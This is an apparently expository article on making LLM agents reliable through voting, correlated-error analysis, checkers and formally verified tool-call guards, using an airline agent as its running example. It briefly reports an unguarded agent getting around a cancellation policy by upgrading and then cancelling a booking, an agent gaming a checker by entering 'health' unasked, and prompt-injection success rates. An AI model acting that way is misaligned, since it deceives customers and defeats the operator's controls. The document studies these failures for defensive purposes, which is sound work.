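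The number 419 recurs because of one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, and the circumcircle has one of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

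Ron and colleagues also published how many pairs of programs failed on identical inputs. Their counts imply that 16 programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Eight were in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. They came from every tool except Codex, whose admitted programs never failed. Changing the language did not help because the mistake was in the geometry, which is the same in every language.

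Another shared failure came from the specification, which has two conditions on the angle formed by three points but doesn't say which way to measure it. A program can test whether the interior angle is less than π − ε, or whether the angle on the other side is greater than π + ε. These tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a supplied comparison function that treats two numbers as equal when their relative difference is small, so the tests can disagree very close to the threshold. The reference program used the first test and the programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second, so the researchers counted the disagreements as failures. More versions can't settle which reading was intended, just as more samples can't settle what the airline's customer meant by an ambiguous request.

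### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority vote in each.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Voting triples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

The mean fell by two thirds, but the median was zero in both cases, so a typical program had nothing to gain. Most of the improvement came from the worst program, which accounts for 56% of single-program failures. The other programs average 173 failures, not far above the 131 for triples. Voting works well against the worst program because the other two programs in a triple don't share most of its failures and can outvote it. Longer testing would also have worked, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 13% chance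 of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

Voting reduced failures from the circumcircle mistake much less. A third of the programs, 16 in all, failed on those 419 inputs, and a quarter of the triples failed because they contained at least two of those programs. In most of the failing triples the third program gave a different answer, so a system that stopped at any disagreement, as the A310's did, would have avoided the error. It would also have stopped in many cases where the majority was right.

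The experiment used one specification and one program per combination of tool, model and language, so it can't show how much worse the results would have been if all the programs had come from one model.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) compares failures across models, prompts and languages. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt and five samples for each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

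They first counted shared failures. If two programs fail F_i and F_j out of T tests, and their failures are independent, they will both fail F_i F_j / T tests on average. For example, if one model fails 20 of an airline's 200 test requests and another fails 30, chance alone would produce about three shared failures, and twelve would be far too many. In the study, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases such as maximum input sizes.

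They then measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of voting. Let R₁ be the average share of problems that one version solves completely, R_vote the share that the vote solves, and R_ind the share it would solve if each version's failures were scattered independently over the tests. *Redundancy effectiveness* is

(R_vote − R₁) / (R_ind − R₁).

A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means that it brought no improvement. The value was 0.43 for groups of three versions and 0.44 for groups of five. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. If failures had been independent, five versions would have reached roughly 0.95. The single-version figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the study's program counts, which imply that only 68% of the retained programs passed every test,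 so the differences in reliability are more informative than the absolute values.

Effectiveness was 0.27 for three versions and 0.24 for five when all the versions came from one model, compared with 0.44 at both sizes when the group mixed models. With three versions, each of the 12 models gained more from being combined with other models than from being combined with more samples of itself. But even the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.

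Programs that look different may still fail in the same way. Python programs had the least similar code of any language in the study, but their failures overlapped the most. Different failures can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem about how values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged.

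Competition problems have precise specifications and one correct behaviour, so Nogueira and colleagues regard them as a best case for independence. They didn't test the largest models available, and the failures of newer models could overlap differently.

### Errors shared between models

The mathematics of the previous section shows why mixing models can help at all. Let θ_A and θ_B be the success rates of models A and B on a task, and μ_A and μ_B their averages over all tasks. If the harness draws one sample from each separately, the chance that both fail on a random task is

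(1 − μ_A)(1 − μ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

For two samples from the same model, the covariance is the variance of θ, which can't be negative. For two different models, the covariance can be smaller, and it is negative if each model tends to succeed on tasks where the other fails. So the benefit of using different models depends on whether they tend to fail on the same tasks.

When two models fail on the same question, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with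 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, as did more accurate models. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. Part of this could come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts every model, and an error in the answer key causes accurate models to be marked wrong together. Still, an airline that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should expect fewer errors, but not more varied ones.

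Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. In separate research, correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors slightly less correlated on average. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one estimate, the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent voters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two copies of one base model, trained with different random seeds, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But the effect of belonging to the same family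 varied between the study's datasets.

Models from the same family don't always have the most similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models that judged factual claims and found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing one judge's verdicts with another system's gained 10 points when the two had the least similar errors and 3 points when they had the most similar, though the study compared only six systems. Models with different product names can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that two models sold by different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

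### When other models outvote the best one

Adding less accurate models to a vote can make the result worse even when their errors are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the best model is right with probability p, and two other models are each right with probability q. The other two change the result only when they both disagree with the best model.

- They correct its mistake with probability (1 − p)q².
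- They overrule its correct answer with probability p(1 − q)².

The vote beats the best model only if the first probability is larger, which means

(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p).

If the best model is right 90% of the time, its odds of being right are 9 to 1, so each of its two partners needs odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%, for the vote to beat the best model alone. With both partners at exactly 75%, the vote is also right 90% of the time. If the partners tend to make the same mistakes as each other, they have to be even more accurate.

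Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a loss of this kind. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on average the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

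The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, so it would help somebody who didn't know which model to trust. But somebody who had tested the models would do better using the best one. Manrique and colleagues say the vote scored below the best model because the models' errors were correlated. Unequal accuracy probably contributed too, because every model had one vote and eight of the 15 scored below 0.73.

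The models' answers also grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing only strong models makes each vote more accurate but tends to select models that answer alike.

### Why varied prompts did not help

Changing the prompt is easier than adding a model, and different instructions might lead one model to reason differently. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this on AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The system took a vote over eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b at a temperature of 1.0. The original prompt asked the model to explore, plan and verify its solution. Three alternatives told it to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall standard techniques.

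| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each prompt | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Working backwards only | 39 |
| Classification only | 36 |

Mixing the prompts produced no visible gain. The equal mixture solved 38 problems, almost exactly the average of the four prompts used separately, 37.8. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The runs with the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and each mixture had only one run, so scores of 38 and 40 are both within the usual range.

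The paper's most convincing explanation is that the alternative prompts were less accurate. Mixing them in replaced good attempts with slightly worse ones, and any extra variety didn't make up for it. Nitarach also argues that a temperature of 1.0 already provides enough variety. If that were the whole explanation, different prompts should help more at a lower temperature, but at 0.5 the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original prompt alone solved 38. These results also come from single runs, but they suggest that the loss of accuracy is the better explanation.

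A further argument in the paper doesn't work. For each problem with both right and wrong attempts, it estimates the correlation between attempts, and all 19 estimates are negative. Nitarach takes this as evidence that there was no correlation left for varied prompts to remove. But suppose v of N attempts are correct, and p = v/N. The paper's formula then gives

[v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / (p(1 − p)) = −1/(N − 1).

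With eight attempts, the formula always gives −0.143, whether one attempt was correct or seven. It uses the same problem's results to estimate both the success rate and the correlation, so it cannot show whether the errors were correlated. Measuring that requires comparing results across problems, as in the earlier intraclass correlation calculation.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the prompt. When both models had eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average, eight fewer than gpt-oss-120b. Nogueira and colleagues also found little benefit from varying the prompt in their code experiments, even when one prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

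### An order of preference

The airline should start with repeated samples from its most accurate model. This does not lower average quality, so it is the baseline that any mixture has to beat. The table ranks the changes the airline could then try, using Nogueira and colleagues' results. The middle column gives redundancy effectiveness for five versions, first when they all share the feature and then when they differ in it. The last column gives the share of programs that were fully correct, which for mixtures is the unweighted average of the reported shares.

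| Change | Redundancy effectiveness | Cost in average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Different models | 0.24 → 0.44 | GPT-OSS alone: 80.0%. With GPT-4.1-mini: 75.6%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash: 62.3% |
| 2. Different programming languages | 0.37 → 0.44 | Java alone: 45.0%. All five languages: 40.2% |
| 3. Different prompts | 0.42 → 0.44 | Step-by-step prompt alone: 42.8%. All three prompts: 40.2% |

The first figures for languages and prompts are already fairly high because groups that shared a language or prompt could still contain several models. Mixing languages helps moderately on average, but the circumcircle mistake shows that it can't be relied on when the difficulty is in the problem itself. It can also lead to more failed attempts. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 78% of the Python attempts passed the admission tests, but only 57% of the Pascal ones did. Mixing languages isn't an option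 for an agent that chooses actions and doesn't write code.

Redundancy effectiveness shouldn't be the only guide to choosing models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest value of any pair, 0.69 with five versions, partly because their failures overlapped least. But the measure compares the vote with the *average* member of the group, and a weak partner lowers that average. A high value therefore doesn't show that the vote beats the best model in the group, which is what matters to the airline.

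The airline can test whether two possible partners would improve on its best model by using a log of how each of the three handled the same test requests. It should count the requests on which the vote corrects the best model and those on which the vote replaces a correct action with a wrong one. If the vote corrects 12 of 500 requests and spoils 20, the partners cause eight more errors than they fix, and the airline should use the extra samples on its best model. It should count round trips and other difficult requests separately, because partners that help with simple cancellations may all misread the same rare case.

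Prompts rank last as a source of variety, but if a new wording makes the agent more accurate on the test requests, the airline should use it for every sample.

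## Checking outputs and rejecting violations

More samples, whether from one model or several, help the airline only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad. The harness can do this with a checker. It draws and checks one output at a time until one passes, then uses that one.

### What filtering achieves

Let α be the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts and β the share of correct ones that it rejects. On a task with success rate θ, a draw is correct and accepted with probability θ(1 − β), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − θ)α. The harness therefore accepts a draw with probability

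A = θ(1 − β) + (1 − θ)α,

and an accepted output is correct with probability

θ(1 − β) / [θ(1 − β) + (1 − θ)α].

The loop takes 1/A draws on average. Suppose the airline's checker has α = 0.2 and β = 0.05.

| Success rate of one draw (θ) | Accuracy after filtering | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 45% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.2 |

The last row could describe round trips, if the agent nearly always proposes cancelling the whole booking. The number of draws doesn't appear in the accuracy formula, so accuracy stays at 20% however many times the harness redraws. With a limit of one draw, the agent acts correctly on 5% of these requests, acts wrongly on 19% and does nothing on 76%. With a limit of five, the figures are 15%, 59% and 26%, so most of the extra actions are wrong.

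Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct output by (1 − β)/α, which is 4.75 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 4. To reach 95% accuracy, the airline would have to lower α to about 4% for requests with θ = 0.45, and to about 0.3% for those with θ = 0.05. Eliminating false rejections would help much less, raising accuracy at θ = 0.45 only from 79.5% to 80.4%.

An average α can also be misleading, because a rule that misses one kind of mistake misses it every time. On a request where the model usually makes that mistake, α may be close to 1, even if the checker catches most errors on other requests.

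### The ceiling in practice

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers used each problem's standard tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

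Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited draws, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile code that passes only because of gaps in the tests. They may be right, but the formula predicts a similar pattern even without this effect, since a lower θ gives lower accuracy after filtering even if α is the same for every model.

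They also penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost C points, and finding no acceptable program earned nothing. With C = 4, the best limit on draws was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even with no penalty for computation.

A low limit can be best because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the airline's requests have θ = 0.95 and half have θ = 0.05, with the same checker as before.

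| Draw that passes the checker | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| First | 83% |
| Second | 44% |
| Third | 24% |

For most easy requests, the first draw passes the check. The chance that a request is hard is 90% after one rejection and 99% after two. A second draw is worth making only if the harm from a wrong action is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one.

The best limit on draws varied between models. For some, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose slowly with the number of draws, so many more draws were worthwhile at low values of C. The models are from 2024 or earlier and the problems are short, so an airline shouldn't apply the same limits to a current agent. But the ceiling applies to any model whose checker has α above zero, and only a better checker or a better model can raise it.

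Newer agent systems use stricter checkers, which test declared rules against actual records. They can run the check while the model is writing a tool call, before the agent starts to act, or just before each call.

### While the model writes a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks a tool call as part of generating it.

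1. The model generates the tool's name and then the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and has the model generate it again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the tools' data and adds the call to the record of earlier steps.
3. A solver determines whether the trajectory could still satisfy every rule, counting steps that the agent may yet take.
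4. If the answer is yes, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C goes back to the beginning of the call and has the model generate another.
5. If the attempts run out, Agent-C issues a harmless error call, which tells the model what may have gone wrong.

Backtracking to an earlier point in the output requires the model's token probabilities, which companies don't fully provide for closed models. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole output and sends the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, an open model. On airline tasks, backtracking wasted about 23 tokens per model call, compared with 498 for starting again. The agent also completed slightly more tasks with backtracking (39.3% against 36.7%).

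Kamath and colleagues prove that no call Agent-C approves makes the rules impossible to satisfy, and that any run that ends normally has satisfied them all. If any obligations are unmet at the end, the run ends in an error state. The proof assumes that the functions reading the tools' data are correct and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. An airline's database changes constantly, so the harness would need to lock the booking or check it again just before executing the call.

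### Before the agent acts

*Soteria* has the model write its whole plan as a short program, with branches that depend on facts the agent will learn as it runs. Dafny, which proves that programs meet their specifications, then checks every path through the plan to ensure that each tool call meets that tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path breaks a policy rule.

For example, suppose a plan looks up a booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects this plan because the policy also requires the agent to confirm that none of the flights has departed. The model receives the error and revises the plan, retrying up to eight times. If it still can't produce a fully verified plan, the agent uses the best partly verified one.

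Checking the whole plan can catch omissions that checking individual calls cannot prevent. In one benchmark, for example, an agent must read a file back after writing it. Dafny can require every path through the plan to include that step.

The guarantee holds only if the tools behave as their contracts describe, every step that relies on a model's judgement meets its stated postcondition, and the plan contains no loops. The agent may still depart from the plan when it acts, so Soteria also has a monitor that checks each call against the rules.

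The monitor was essential for full compliance. On airline tasks, 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs obeyed all the rules with an unverified plan, 80% with a verified plan, and 100% when the monitor was added. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 58% and 100%.

### At each tool call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put the check between the agent and its tools. Their system, LeanGuard, takes the proposed call and reads the relevant facts from the live database. It then evaluates the policy in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. It allows a call only if

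(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs).

The last condition means that missing data can't authorize anything. LeanGuard also ties the customer's consent to one exact action and one state of the database, and the agent can use that consent only once. If an airline customer agreed to cancel a Tuesday booking and the booking then changed, the agent would have to ask again.

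Sankar and colleagues prove that the program making these decisions agrees with a separate mathematical definition of the policy for every possible history, which rules out bugs in the evaluation itself. The guarantee assumes that the policy is right, that the database facts are accurate, and that every consequential call goes through LeanGuard. The proof does not cover turning a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, another model did this and sometimes made mistakes.

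LeanGuard also can't stop harm that the agent does through its replies. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it.

### Safety and task completion

The table compares agents with and without each system. The first four rows cover airline tasks, and the last combines airline, retail and telecom tasks.

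| System | Agent's model | Runs with no violation | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5 | 71% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini | 64% → 100% | 34% → 60% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% → 100% | 52% → 88% |
| LeanGuard | Five Qwen models | 98% → 100% | 72.7% → 70.9% |

The 100% figures don't test the rules, because the same rules defined a violation, as in Yang and colleagues' robot experiments. α is effectively zero for violations of declared rules but not for wrong outputs in general, because 40% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs with Soteria obeyed every rule and still failed the task.

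For Agent-C and Soteria, a run counts as successful only if it completes the task and breaks no rule, so preventing violations can raise the score without helping the agent complete more tasks. When runs that broke rules are also counted, Soteria raised Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate on the airline tasks from 64% to 88%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, Soteria lowered the same model's completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6%, although more of its runs both completed the task and obeyed the rules.

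Soteria's main results come from one run per task. *Soteria* also reports five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with only three planning retries. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec rules, and the confidence intervals overlapped. AgentSpec let through about four violations per run of the 50 tasks, while Soteria let through none. So for this model, the evidence for Soteria over AgentSpec is stronger on safety than on task completion. Soteria cost about four times as much per task as running the agent with no guard.

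With LeanGuard and feedback after each refusal, agents succeeded slightly less often, but the difference was within the range of chance. LeanGuard's benefit was also small, because unguarded agents made forbidden changes in only about 2% of runs. The benefit of a guard is clearer under attack. In 17 retail tasks where users tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do something forbidden, the agent caused the intended harm 29% of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C.

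Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agent wasn't allowed to make any changes in these tests, so its success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks were the only ones in which the guard stopped attacks without also blocking useful work, because they rarely required changes. Success on legitimate telecom tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

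An airline that can run only one of these checks should run it immediately before each call, because that is the last chance to stop an action. A whole-plan check is worth adding for tasks that require later steps or could leave the agent unable to finish.

### Redrawing or repairing

After rejecting an output, the harness can sample again from the original prompt or tell the model what was wrong and ask for a correction.

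Explaining why a call was blocked works better than simply refusing it. In one version of their experiment, Sankar and colleagues told the agent only that its call had not gone through. In another, they told it which rule it had broken and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. The explanation reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

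Repair helped Soteria's planner more. With a library of ready-made procedures, it produced a valid plan on the first attempt in 33 of 68 cases, and in 65 after rounds of error messages. But neither study tested starting again from the original prompt, so they don't show that repair is better than redrawing.

Sometimes a program can repair a rejected call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes spending another 70, LeanGuard's search can reduce the amount to 40 and prove that the policy allows it. The policy's author has to specify which changes preserve the user's intent. In tests on recorded refusals, the search found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of an argument's value, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so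 the effect on task success is unknown.

When the harness redraws from the same prompt, each draw has the same θ and the draws are conditionally independent. Repair changes these probabilities because a repaired output depends on the rejected one and on the checker's message. The message may raise θ, but the failed attempt may also lead the model to repeat itself, as happened with the small coding models described earlier.

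The message can raise α too, because it reveals what the checker tests. If it lists health and weather as the only valid reasons for cancelling an insured ticket, the airline's agent may enter "health" without asking the customer. Similarly, in one of Soteria's unguarded runs, the agent used its knowledge of the cancellation policy to get around it, by upgrading a booking to business class and then cancelling it.

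Suppose feedback raises θ from 0.45 to 0.60 but doubles α from 0.2 to 0.4. Accuracy after filtering falls from 80% to 78%, although the model is right more often. The airline should therefore measure α separately for repaired outputs.

To keep some independence, the harness can start several attempts from the original prompt and give each one only its own error messages. The attempts remain independent of one another given the prompt, but successive versions within an attempt depend on earlier ones, so each attempt should count as one sample in a vote. If the checker discovers a fact, however, such as that the booking contains both flights, the harness should give it to every new sample.

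### Models as checkers

Some constraints require judging meaning, such as whether the customer's reply counts as consent. To check these, an airline may have to use another LLM or ask the agent's own model to review its work.

Self-review was a weak safeguard in Soteria's experiments. One baseline asked the model that had proposed each call to check it against the full policy. On the airline tasks, the share of runs with no violation rose from 64% to 76% for GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 58% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it stayed at 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that misreads the policy when choosing an action may misread it the same way when reviewing that action.

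A separate judge can make different mistakes from the agent and still be a poor filter. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to check policies, with a Qwen3-32B agent on retail tasks. The share of runs with no violation rose from 38% to 77%, but the share that succeeded without a violation fell from 26% to 10%.

Asking the same judge several times adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, with ten ratings per item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all their tests, no number of repeated ratings would have been equivalent to more than 3.13 independent ones.

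The effect on α follows from the correlation. Suppose the harness asks a judge twice and accepts an output only if it approves both times. If two ratings of the same wrong output have correlation ρ, the chance that both are approvals is

α² + ρα(1 − α).

If a rating accepts a violating output with probability α = 0.2, two ratings both accept it 4% of the time when they are independent, but 17% of the time when their correlation is ρ = 0.8. Suppose 45% of the outputs for a request are correct (θ = 0.45) and a rating rejects a correct output with probability β = 0.05. Requiring a second rating to accept the output then raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 80% to only 82% if the ratings have the same correlation on correct outputs, compared with 95% if they are independent.

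Choosing a better judge can matter much more. The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested, with one billion parameters, accepted 79% of wrong answers and rejected 12% of right ones. As a filter, it would raise accuracy from 45% to 48%. The best model's two error rates added up to 9.4%. If they were equal, the model would raise accuracy to 94%. But these judges had a reference answer, which an airline doesn't have when a new request arrives.

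Repeated ratings can also give a false idea of the judge's accuracy. A standard statistical method estimates a judge's error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels, by assuming that the ratings are independent once the true answer is known. In all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's tests, this method underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% interval for α never contained the value calculated from human labels. A version that allows for correlation did much better on the balanced set, but it needs at least five ratings per item and doesn't help with a judge that accepts right and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate. The airline should measure α and β on human-labelled cases.

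A judge may be more useful for reviewing completed runs. Sankar and colleagues had a model review runs in which LeanGuard had approved every call, then audited the 88 it flagged. Some of the flags were mistakes by the judge, including 18 for activating roaming when the customer's phone was abroad. Others revealed requirements that the formal rules didn't cover. A false alarm in such a review takes some staff time but doesn't block a customer's request.

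### When to stop

The loop needs a rule for giving up, and the formula can supply one. Suppose a correct action gains 1 compared with handing the request to a person, and a wrong one loses C. Ignoring the cost of computation, another draw is worthwhile only if

[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − β) / α] > C.

Suppose a correctly handled cancellation saves the airline $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $200, so C = 40. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the agent should attempt only requests where θ is above 89%. If the airline lowers α to 0.01, the threshold falls to 30%, so a better checker lets the agent handle much harder requests.

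The airline can estimate θ from logs of similar requests and lower its estimate after each rejection. A request with θ = 0.95 has less than a 1% chance of two rejections in a row with this checker, so a request with two rejections is probably not an easy one.

Some situations call for stopping whatever the estimate:

- The checker can't get the data it needs, or the solver runs out of time.
- No useful action satisfies all the constraints, so every further draw will fail.
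- An action has gone through but its postcondition doesn't hold. Soteria aborts the run in this case, because the tool isn't behaving as its contract says and the earlier proofs may no longer apply.
- The agent doesn't know whether its last action went through. LeanGuard then keeps the action on record as used and doesn't retry it automatically.

When the loop stops, the harness should send the request and the reasons for the rejections to a person. It should never carry out the last rejected output, because the checker was meant to block that output. RefineAct's agent could carry out a rejected output after three failed revisions.

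Agents can also give up too easily. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 made the necessary change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and passed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it identified the customer, the order and the product, then passed the exchange to a human without attempting it. With a plan from Soteria that specified which change to make and when, it completed the exchange.

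## Choosing among the outputs that pass

After the checker rejects the outputs that violate constraints, the remaining outputs may still propose different actions. The harness can treat them as votes and choose the most common action, but it needs a rule for when two outputs count as proposing the same one.

### When two outputs count as the same answer

Suppose five samples for the airline request pass the checks. Three list the details of the Tuesday cancellation and ask the customer to confirm, each in different words. The other two make an identical call that hands the customer to a human. If the harness compares the exact text, the handoff wins because it has two votes and each version of the question has one. If the harness counts the three questions as the same answer, the question wins 3–2.

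| Comparison | Two outputs match if | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The text is identical | Separates answers that differ only in wording |
| Equal tool arguments | They call the same tool with the same arguments, once dates and names are in a standard form | Separates different calls that have the same effect |
| Equal resulting state | They would leave the database in the same state | Merges a run that asked for consent with one that didn't |
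| Similar meaning | A model finds the texts close enough | Merges sentences that differ in one important word |

Comparing tool arguments suits a single proposed action. Comparing the resulting state suits a sequence of actions, because two runs can cancel the same bookings in a different order. Neither method works for messages to the customer, which have no tool arguments and don't change the database. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira et al., 2026) compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Its system groups outputs whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer. But "cancel the Tuesday flight" and "cancel the Friday flight" may also be similar enough to be grouped together. It would be safer for the airline to extract the proposed action and booking number from each message and compare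 those.

### Stopping once one answer leads by k

A fixed number of votes is wasteful when the samples agree and may be too few when they don't. Under the lead-by-k rule, the harness keeps drawing samples until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, it could stop at 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2.

To find how often this rule picks the right answer, suppose there are only two answers and each vote is correct with probability p. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now switch every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that the correct answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio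 holds for the totals:

P(correct wins) / P(wrong wins) = (p / (1 − p))^k.

One of the answers gets k ahead eventually, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and

P(correct wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a task has s steps and the harness votes on each, the chance that every vote is right is this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the result for a million steps when a single sample is right 99% of the time.

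| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the required lead k by one makes an error at each step about 99 times less likely, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The average number of votes is about k/(2p − 1), which is slightly more than k when p is high.

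The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose one step in the million has p = 0.4. With k = 4, the vote gets that step right only 16% of the time, so the whole task can't succeed more often than that. Raising k to 10 lowers the limit to 2%, because a longer vote settles more reliably on the most common answer, which at this step is wrong.

The formula also assumes that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. When errors are scattered, it underestimates how often voting picks the right answer, because the right answer can then win without a majority, as in Bay and Yearick's maths problems.

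When the harness votes only on outputs that have passed the checker, p is the share of those outputs that are correct. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct output by (1 − β)/α, and voting then raises the odds to the power k:

final odds = [θ/(1 − θ) × (1 − β)/α]^k.

On the airline's hard requests, where θ = 0.45, a vote with k = 3 and no checker is right 35% of the time. Adding the earlier checker (α = 0.2, β = 0.05) raises this to 98%. But when θ = 0.05, the wrong answer is still four times as common as the right one among the outputs that pass the same checker, and the vote is right less than 2% of the time.

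### A million steps without an error

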